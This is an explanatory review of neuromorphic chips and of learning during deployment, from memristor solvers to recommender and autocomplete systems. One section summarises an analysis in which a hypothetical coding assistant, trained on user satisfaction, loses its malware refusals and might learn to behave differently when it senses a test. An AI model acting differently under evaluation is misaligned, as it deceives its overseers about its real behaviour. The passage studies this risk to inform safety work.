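Drift is fast enough to serve as a clock because it follows a power law. With an exponent of 0.1, a cell's conductance halves each time the time since writing grows about a thousandfold. A cell written a microsecond ago therefore halves its conductance in about a millisecond, while an old cell could take weeks. Although drift ruins stored weights, it is predictable enough for timing if the chip uses it soon after writing and the team has characterised the cells well.

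The 40-nanometre chip runs at 50 MHz, and its memristor arrays take up 0.28 square millimetres. The weights form matrices of up to 128 × 128, and each weight has one of 16 levels. One iteration of the solver takes 2.12 ms at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Peking University reports that the chip is 3.8 to 36 times faster than specialised digital chips for the same calculation and uses 12 to 25 times less power.

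The test task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain from a noisy MRI scan. The solver starts with a smooth closed surface and moves its points continuously until the surface fits the scan, which helps prevent holes and self-intersections. Maier reports that the chip took 426 ms at the tightest tolerance and 3.8 ms at the loosest, while a GPU took between 1.8 and 21 seconds.

刁 (2026) reports in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* that the chip is 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU. Dividing Maier's figures gives nearly the same range, from about 49 at the tightest tolerance to 474 at the loosest. The widely reported factor of 478 therefore seems to come from the least accurate setting, and a user who needs precision should expect about 50. These comparisons also combine times measured on the chip with a simulation of the rest of the system, so they don't compare two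 complete machines.

#### Does this chip learn?

The chip appears to run a network trained elsewhere. Maier describes circuits that write each weight and check its value before the array uses the weights to calculate f. Maier, Peking University and 刁 do not mention updating the weights from data, and none of the reported results measures learning. The conductances that drift during use represent the step size, which the solver replaces as it runs, so they hold temporary state rather than stored knowledge.

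The phase-change chip supplies neural dynamics in a narrower sense than BrainScaleS-2. A BrainScaleS-2 neuron's voltage follows its equation continuously, whereas the phase-change chip moves through discrete steps, as a digital solver would, and its physics supplies the products and the step size. The time in its equation is also artificial, because it measures how far the surface has deformed while the scan stays the same. The university's headline about matching the speed of the brain refers to completing a solver step within 10 ms, not to how the chip would behave in a changing world.

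### Circuits that settle

In 2024 Jérémie Laydevant, Danijela Marković and Julie Grollier trained a network on handwritten digits using a D-Wave machine, whose many coupled elements settle into a low-energy arrangement. They used equilibrium propagation, a training method that compares two settled states. The machine found these states, but a conventional computer compared them and calculated the new connection strengths. The network performed about as well as a software version.

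Sam Dillavou and colleagues built a circuit that learns without a processor to calculate the updates. It is a network of transistors that act as adjustable resistors, and it uses a method closely related to equilibrium propagation. They built the network twice so that they wouldn't have to store each connection's earlier value. One copy settles freely while the other is pulled toward the target, and a small circuit at each connection compares the two and adjusts both. In 2024 they reported that the network, which had only a few dozen connections, had learned nonlinear regression and the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

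### Dynamics, learning or both

| System | Neural dynamics | On-chip learning | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 prototype | yes, analog neurons | yes, from rewards | 32 neurons, 1,024 connections |
| Four linked BrainScaleS-2 chips | yes, analog neurons | possible, but not tested at this size | 2,048 neurons, about 524,000 connections |
| Phase-change chip of 2026 | yes, through a step-by-step solver | none reported | weight matrices up to 128 × 128 |
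| Tsinghua memristor chip | no | yes, mostly improving a working network | small conventional networks |
| Dalgaty's memristor array | no | yes, from a stored dataset | 16,384 devices |
| Dillavou's transistor network | yes, but it only settles | yes, without a processor | a few dozen connections |

The BrainScaleS-2 prototype comes closest to what advocates of neuromorphic hardware want, because its neurons' states evolved over time while it learned from the results of its own actions. But its task was small enough to fit in a table with 32 entries. The fully connected network of 1,000 neurons used earlier to compare learning rules has a million connections and would fill about eight of the present chips, which the linked system could accommodate. Showing that such a network can learn a changing task without forgetting what it learned before would be much better evidence than another speed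 measurement.

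## Surveys of the field and observation of systems in use

The largest neuromorphic machines can hold more than a billion neurons, and several companies sell neuromorphic chips, but most of these systems run networks trained elsewhere. Learning during use is already common on ordinary processors, where developers often release the results as a series of fixed versions.

### The largest machines

Kudithipudi and colleagues chart the number of neurons in neuromorphic systems since the 1960s. Their figure for Loihi 2 is 1.15 billion, the capacity of Hala Point, a 1,152-chip machine that Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Their figure for SpiNNaker 2 is 5.2 billion, about 6 per cent of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. They expected a system with more than 10 billion neurons to exist by 2026.

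These numbers describe how many neurons a machine could hold under good conditions. Fewer fit when it simulates a real nervous system. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that another team put the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. That is fewer than 12,000 neurons per chip, while Hala Point's headline figure is based on about a million. At the fly's density, all 1,152 of Hala Point's chips would hold about 13 million neurons. This is probably because irregular connections use up a chip's memory and routing capacity long before it runs out of neurons.

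The fly simulation is impressive. Aimone, a neuroscientist at Sandia, reports that neuromorphic hardware simulates small wiring diagrams 100 times faster. But the connections came from a map of a real brain, so the chips did not have to learn them.

The language model that Steven Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 in 2025 had also finished training beforehand. It has 370 million parameters and avoids most multiplications by restricting its main weights to −1, 0 and 1. It carries a recurrent state from token to token, which suits a chip whose neurons have state. Abreu and colleagues reported up to three times the throughput of a conventional language model on a small GPU, with half the energy. The network that learned by e-prop on the SpiNNaker 2 prototype had 25,000 weights, about 15,000 times fewer than the language model. Nobody appears to have used Hala Point or a SpiNNaker 2 machine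 to train a network as large as the language model.

The peak efficiency of neuromorphic chips gives little reason to move large-scale training to them. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 15 trillion operations per second per watt for Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker 2 and 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Nvidia's figure assumes that half the network's weights are zero. Without that assumption it is about 2.8 trillion, which makes Loihi 2 about five times as efficient as the GPU and SpiNNaker 2 a little more than twice as efficient. Hajizada and colleagues measured much larger advantages when a chip learned from one video frame at a time, a job that leaves most of a GPU idle. Katti and colleagues do not expect racks of neuromorphic chips to join GPUs in data centres soon, because the software is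 immature and the chips can't yet process large batches.

Kudithipudi and colleagues define scale as the ability to work at the size, speed and energy that complex real tasks require, and they don't treat neuron counts as the goal either. They say a large network of small devices could qualify. By this definition the field has not yet had its "AlexNet moment", a reference to the image classifier that won computer-vision researchers over to deep learning in 2012 and needed only two GPUs. They list lifelong learning among the medium-term questions and safety-critical uses among the long-term ones. They also think the field has attracted less investment because it lacks a mathematical proof of advantage like the one that attracted money to quantum computing.

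Research on continual learning with neuromorphic methods is at an even earlier stage. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (Minhas, Putra and colleagues, 2024) surveys eight families of methods, with applications in robots and autonomous vehicles, and calls for standard benchmarks. Most evaluations of this kind still run in software simulation, as the *CLANE* study noted. Minhas and colleagues describe conventional deep networks as less suitable for online continual learning because they need heavy computation and learn through global error signals. Companies already update conventional models during use, so these models can't be less suitable for every task.

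### Chips on sale

A market forecast cited by Kudithipudi and colleagues puts sales of neuromorphic chips at $556.6 million in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre sales passed $100 billion in its financial year to January 2025, about 200 times as much. The table compares three companies' products with NorthPole, an IBM research chip often listed alongside them.

| Chip | Main use | Learns after sale | Where the weights come from |
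|---|---|---|---|
| BrainChip Akida (AKD1000) | images, sound and other sensor data | yes, in the last layer | offline training, then a few labelled examples from the user |
| Innatera Pulsar | sensors that are always on | no documented weight updates | offline training |
| SynSense Speck and Xylo | event cameras (Speck), sound and movement (Xylo) | no | offline training |
| IBM NorthPole | image and language models | no | offline training |

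Akida is the exception, but according to BrainChip's developer documentation, it can learn only in its last layer, where each weight and input is limited to one bit. Developers train the earlier layers on a conventional computer. The device's owner can then show it a few examples of a new object or spoken word, and one or more neurons in the last layer come to represent the new class. This is the same frozen-extractor design as in CLP-SNN and *CLANE*, and it has the same limits.

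Developers use software from Innatera and SynSense to train spiking networks by gradient descent and then copy the weights to the chip. NorthPole saves energy by keeping its weights beside its arithmetic circuits, which is one of the defining features of neuromorphic hardware, but it has neither neural dynamics nor learning. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it out of their chart because neurons are not its basic units of computation.

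Engineers had known for years how to put learning circuits on a chip when SynSense and Innatera released products without them. In 2015, *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor* described a learning chip with 256 neurons and 128,000 synapses. The 2021 review *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* lists it as one of five examples of on-chip learning, along with Loihi, BrainScaleS, DynapSEL and ODIN. All five came from universities or Intel's research programme.

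### Whether a commercial chip should learn

In 2017 Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, said that nobody had shown a high-volume application in which neuromorphic hardware beat the alternative. He guessed, with 80 per cent confidence, that such chips would be ready for mobile phones in five years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. In the same article Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that any energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was considered. Nearly nine years later, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Tobi Delbruck, a neuromorphic engineer at ETH Zurich, still expected neuromorphic ideas to reach mass-market phones in the next few years.

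Muir and Sheik, who work at SynSense, think the way to commercial success is now clear. They argue that companies needed to work out how to program a neuromorphic chip for any given job and how to deploy the result on many chips. Their answer to the first problem is gradient training. With surrogate gradients and open-source tools, a developer can train a deep spiking network much like an ordinary one. Older methods required an expert to wire each network by hand or relied on a local learning rule that might not find anything useful.

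Digital circuits are replacing analog ones in newer neuromorphic devices, so a developer can train a network once and copy the same weights to every chip. Analog chips need individual correction for their flaws, and if that took one minute per chip, a million chips would occupy a test bench for almost two years. Digital chips don't need this correction, which was the best practical reason for on-chip learning.

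Katti and colleagues think the best near-term prospects are chips that run networks at low power after the networks have been trained elsewhere. Delbruck, who has spent a career in the field, writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back."

Giacomo Indiveri of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, who co-founded SynSense, takes a different view of the field's purpose. The title of Indiveri's 2024 talk to the Swiss Physical Society listed "on-line learning circuits" beside spiking networks. In 2025 Indiveri published "Neuromorphic is dead. Long live neuromorphic." in *Neuron*. According to a summary by NeuroBriefs (2026), Indiveri argues that marketing has stretched the word "neuromorphic" to cover conventional digital systems, and that the large gains in efficiency will come only from designs based on how brains work. The dispute is partly about terminology, but Indiveri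 is also predicting that companies will miss those gains by pursuing smaller ones that are easier to achieve.

The wearables review makes a more specific case for adaptation. Developers train medical devices on data from many patients, but signals differ between patients. Suppose a healthy reading is 1 for one patient and 2 for another, and illness adds 1 to each. A reading of 2 then means illness in the first patient and health in the second, so no single threshold works for both. The review says that chips that adapt on the device could be "a game changer" for personalised medicine.

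The need is real, but changing the weights is only one way to meet it. In this example, a device could subtract a running average of each patient's healthy readings, which requires storing one number and changing no weights. A patient whose signals differ in a more complicated way might need a new last layer, which a nurse could train once when fitting the device. Continued learning on the chip makes sense when the signals keep changing, the device has access to the correct answers, and it can't send data to a phone or a server. An implant might meet all three conditions, but a doorbell camera probably wouldn't, since its maker can send it new weights overnight.

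Muir and Sheik seem right about most products that companies can sell now. They show that customers can get most of what they currently want without adaptation, though adaptation could still have value. Kudithipudi and colleagues make a related point about the whole field, that most users will not switch unless they can clearly see an advantage.

### Learning in use on ordinary hardware

Recommendation systems are probably the largest example of learning during use. New videos and products appear all the time, and a model trained last month has no information about those added since. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described its system Monolith in 2022. Each user and item has its own short list of weights, called an embedding, and shared layers combine these embeddings to predict what a person will click. The system trains on the stream of clicks, and about once a minute it copies the changed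 embeddings to the machines that serve users. It updates the shared layers much less often.

This design limits forgetting for the same reason that sparse coding does. A click on one video changes that video's embedding and leaves millions of others unchanged. The shared layers, where new data could damage old knowledge, change slowly.

In 2025 the developers of the coding tool Cursor said they trained its autocomplete model by reinforcement learning on whether users accepted its suggestions. They released a new version, collected users' responses and trained again, in a cycle of about two hours. The model learns from the results of its own actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but each version's weights stay fixed while it is in use.

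Some models are small enough to retrain from scratch each time they are used. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026) describes a production system that predicts demand for online services, so that each service gets enough computers in advance. It refits a simple linear model for every prediction, using about 192 data points (four days in half-hour steps). With ten inputs, each fit takes about 20,000 multiplications, which even a microcontroller could do in well under a second. The developers also tried a convolutional network, but it overfitted the small dataset.

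This system learns online without eligibility traces, replay or a special chip. It is also designed to forget everything older than four days. That helps when traffic patterns change, but the model can't use last Monday's traffic to predict this Monday's unless the inputs include older data.

*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a larger model, LEAP, which predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware and places them accordingly. Each night it retrains on the last 30 days, about 750,000 attempted jobs, and the developers hold out the most recent day to measure its accuracy. The speed of every job that LEAP places becomes training data for the next night. A new result arrives every 3.5 seconds on average, and an ordinary computer could make a small update in that time. Instead, each night's retraining produces a numbered version that never changes. The rest of the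 system uses a pointer to find the version in service, so engineers can test a new one without switching to it.

Factories usually compromise by using a large fixed network with a small part that adapts. Chip makers use "virtual metrology" to predict the properties of a silicon wafer from machine data, because measuring every wafer would take too long. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a fixed main network with two small adapters that change after each wafer. On two sets of real factory data, this design ranked better on average than the other offline and online methods tested.

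For visual inspection, even less may have to change. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a detector with a frozen main network showed no measurable forgetting on a standard set of product images, as expected with frozen weights. Another detector, which replayed old examples, forgot very little. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection systems that keep learning, warns that such systems can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production.

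Bosch updates a chatbot's stored knowledge instead of changing its model's weights. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes the chatbot, which has answered maintenance questions on one of the company's production lines for eight months. It looks up past faults in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Staff use operators' feedback to find gaps in the graph, and an engineer can read and correct every entry. By April 2026 the chatbot had given 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400, or 3.75 per cent of all answers, were wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag.

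Published work often uses "online learning" to describe much slower updating. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (Zhang, Cade and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 7,861 vehicle repairs from 2013 to 2020 to predict how long a repair would take. The network then predicted repair times for the first four months of 2021, trained on the actual results, and predicted the next four months. A single update after four months is continual learning in a batch. The reported accuracy of 78 per cent comes from held-out 2013–2020 records, so it doesn't measure how well the model coped with later change.

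| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | the whole model, refitted from recent data | every prediction |
| Virtual metrology | two small adapters | every wafer, in tests on factory data |
| ByteDance's recommender | embeddings, and shared layers less often | about every minute |
| Cursor's autocomplete | the model's weights | about every two hours |
| LEAP | the whole model | every night |
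| Vehicle repair model | the model's weights | once, after four months |
| Bosch's chatbot | the knowledge graph, not the weights | as staff fill gaps |

Most of these intervals are spent waiting for results to learn from, so a faster chip wouldn't shorten them much. A model can't learn how long a repair took until the repair is finished, and Cursor's developers have to wait for enough programmers to respond to a new version.

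### Tests that go out of date

Developers also keep weights fixed so that the model people use is the one that was tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how those tests would become outdated if a model kept learning. For now, a language model's evaluation stays valid until the next version because conversations with users don't change the weights. If they did, then after six months of use the evaluation would describe a model that no longer existed.

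Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to refusals, most of them for good reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If 95 out of 100 are honest, the assistant gets 95 signals that it should have complied for every five cases in which complying would have been dangerous, and nobody may ever report those five. Training on satisfaction therefore weakens the refusals without anyone attacking the model. The assistant could also learn dangerous skills from legitimate experts, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

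The training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so catastrophic forgetting could erase it. Nobody can reliably remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights either, whereas a developer can simply delete a harmful document that a model retrieves. The developer could restore an earlier copy of the model, but it would lose everything it had learned since.

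Test results can become invalid even when a model's weights are frozen. In *Continual Learning in Practice*, written at Amazon, Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019) pointed out that checks made at release expire when the data change. Suppose a fixed classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on familiar inputs and 60 per cent on unfamiliar ones. If 5 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar at release, its accuracy is 97 per cent. If the unfamiliar share later rises to 40 per cent, accuracy falls to 83 per cent, even though the weights haven't changed. Diethe and colleagues concluded that deployed models should be updated continuously.

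Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of test. Fixed weights keep the model the same for every input, so an investigator can reproduce a failure and a regulator can tell which model a certificate covers. But a fixed model can become less accurate as the world changes. For the owner of a price predictor, an outdated model may be a bigger danger than one that changes. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, change is more likely to be the bigger danger.

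The Oxford analysis suggests several remedies:

- Developers could limit how far a model may move from its tested state and test it again when it reaches the limit.
- They could log what it learned, so that others can trace a change in behaviour.
- They could separate the parts that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn.
- Regulators could monitor a model throughout its use.

None of these is fully developed. Testing a model continually might also teach it to recognise tests. Developers could avoid that by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the copy soon goes out of date. If the tests take a day and the model updates every minute, the copy is 1,440 updates behind when they finish.

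According to the January 2026 analysis, the most advanced models do not yet have continual learning at scale and may not have it for some time.

### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification rather than the computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and approvals apply to one exact file. Any ordinary update produces a different file, so the testing, review and approval have to start again. The paper proposes a way for the model to learn without changing the file.

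Developers often store each weight of a released model in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values within each block of weights. Every exact weight is rounded to the nearest one. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A stored value of 0.2 then stands for anything between 0.15 and 0.25, and Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell. If learning moves the weight to 0.238, rounding still gives 0.2. (Real 4-bit formats space their values unevenly, but the principle is the same.)

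Their method, CellFill, calculates the weight in use as

w = ŵ + M tanh(u)

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance the weight may safely move and u is what training adjusts. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. In the example, M is 0.05 and u = 1 gives 0.238. The changes go into a separate file, and subtracting them restores the released model exactly.

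The cells have room for a surprising amount of new information. On published 4-bit models, the method stored 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of facts, most of which Liu and colleagues had checked were new to the model. When a model learned several tasks in turn, it forgot earlier ones, as usual. In one sequence, it kept only 19.3 per cent of what it had learned from the first task after five more updates. Replaying old material raised that to 84.8 per cent.

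The room also runs out, and the developer renews it by rounding the updated weights to a new set of stored values. This creates a new release that needs its own tests. In two runs, Liu and colleagues taught a model of 8 billion parameters six tasks and renewed the file after every second task. The model avoided catastrophic forgetting, keeping at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier task. But it lost plasticity, as its score on newly taught tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 over the other. Its general abilities also declined, with a drop of 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

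A model can change even when its original file stays the same. Liu and colleagues say that the original tests do not carry over to the updated version, because it behaves differently. There is still a fixed reference that anyone can return to and a record of exactly what was added, which are useful for auditing and make a bad update easy to withdraw.

One of their failures bears directly on the Oxford proposal to limit how far a model may drift. They took an update whose training had gone wrong and forced every weight back inside its cell, so that each was within its permitted distance. The model was still useless, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of about 2 million, compared with roughly 10 to 30 for working models in the same experiments. Limiting drift therefore requires measuring behaviour as well as weights before each update reaches users. If those measurements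 take a few hours, a developer can update the model every night, as LEAP's developers do, but not after every observation.
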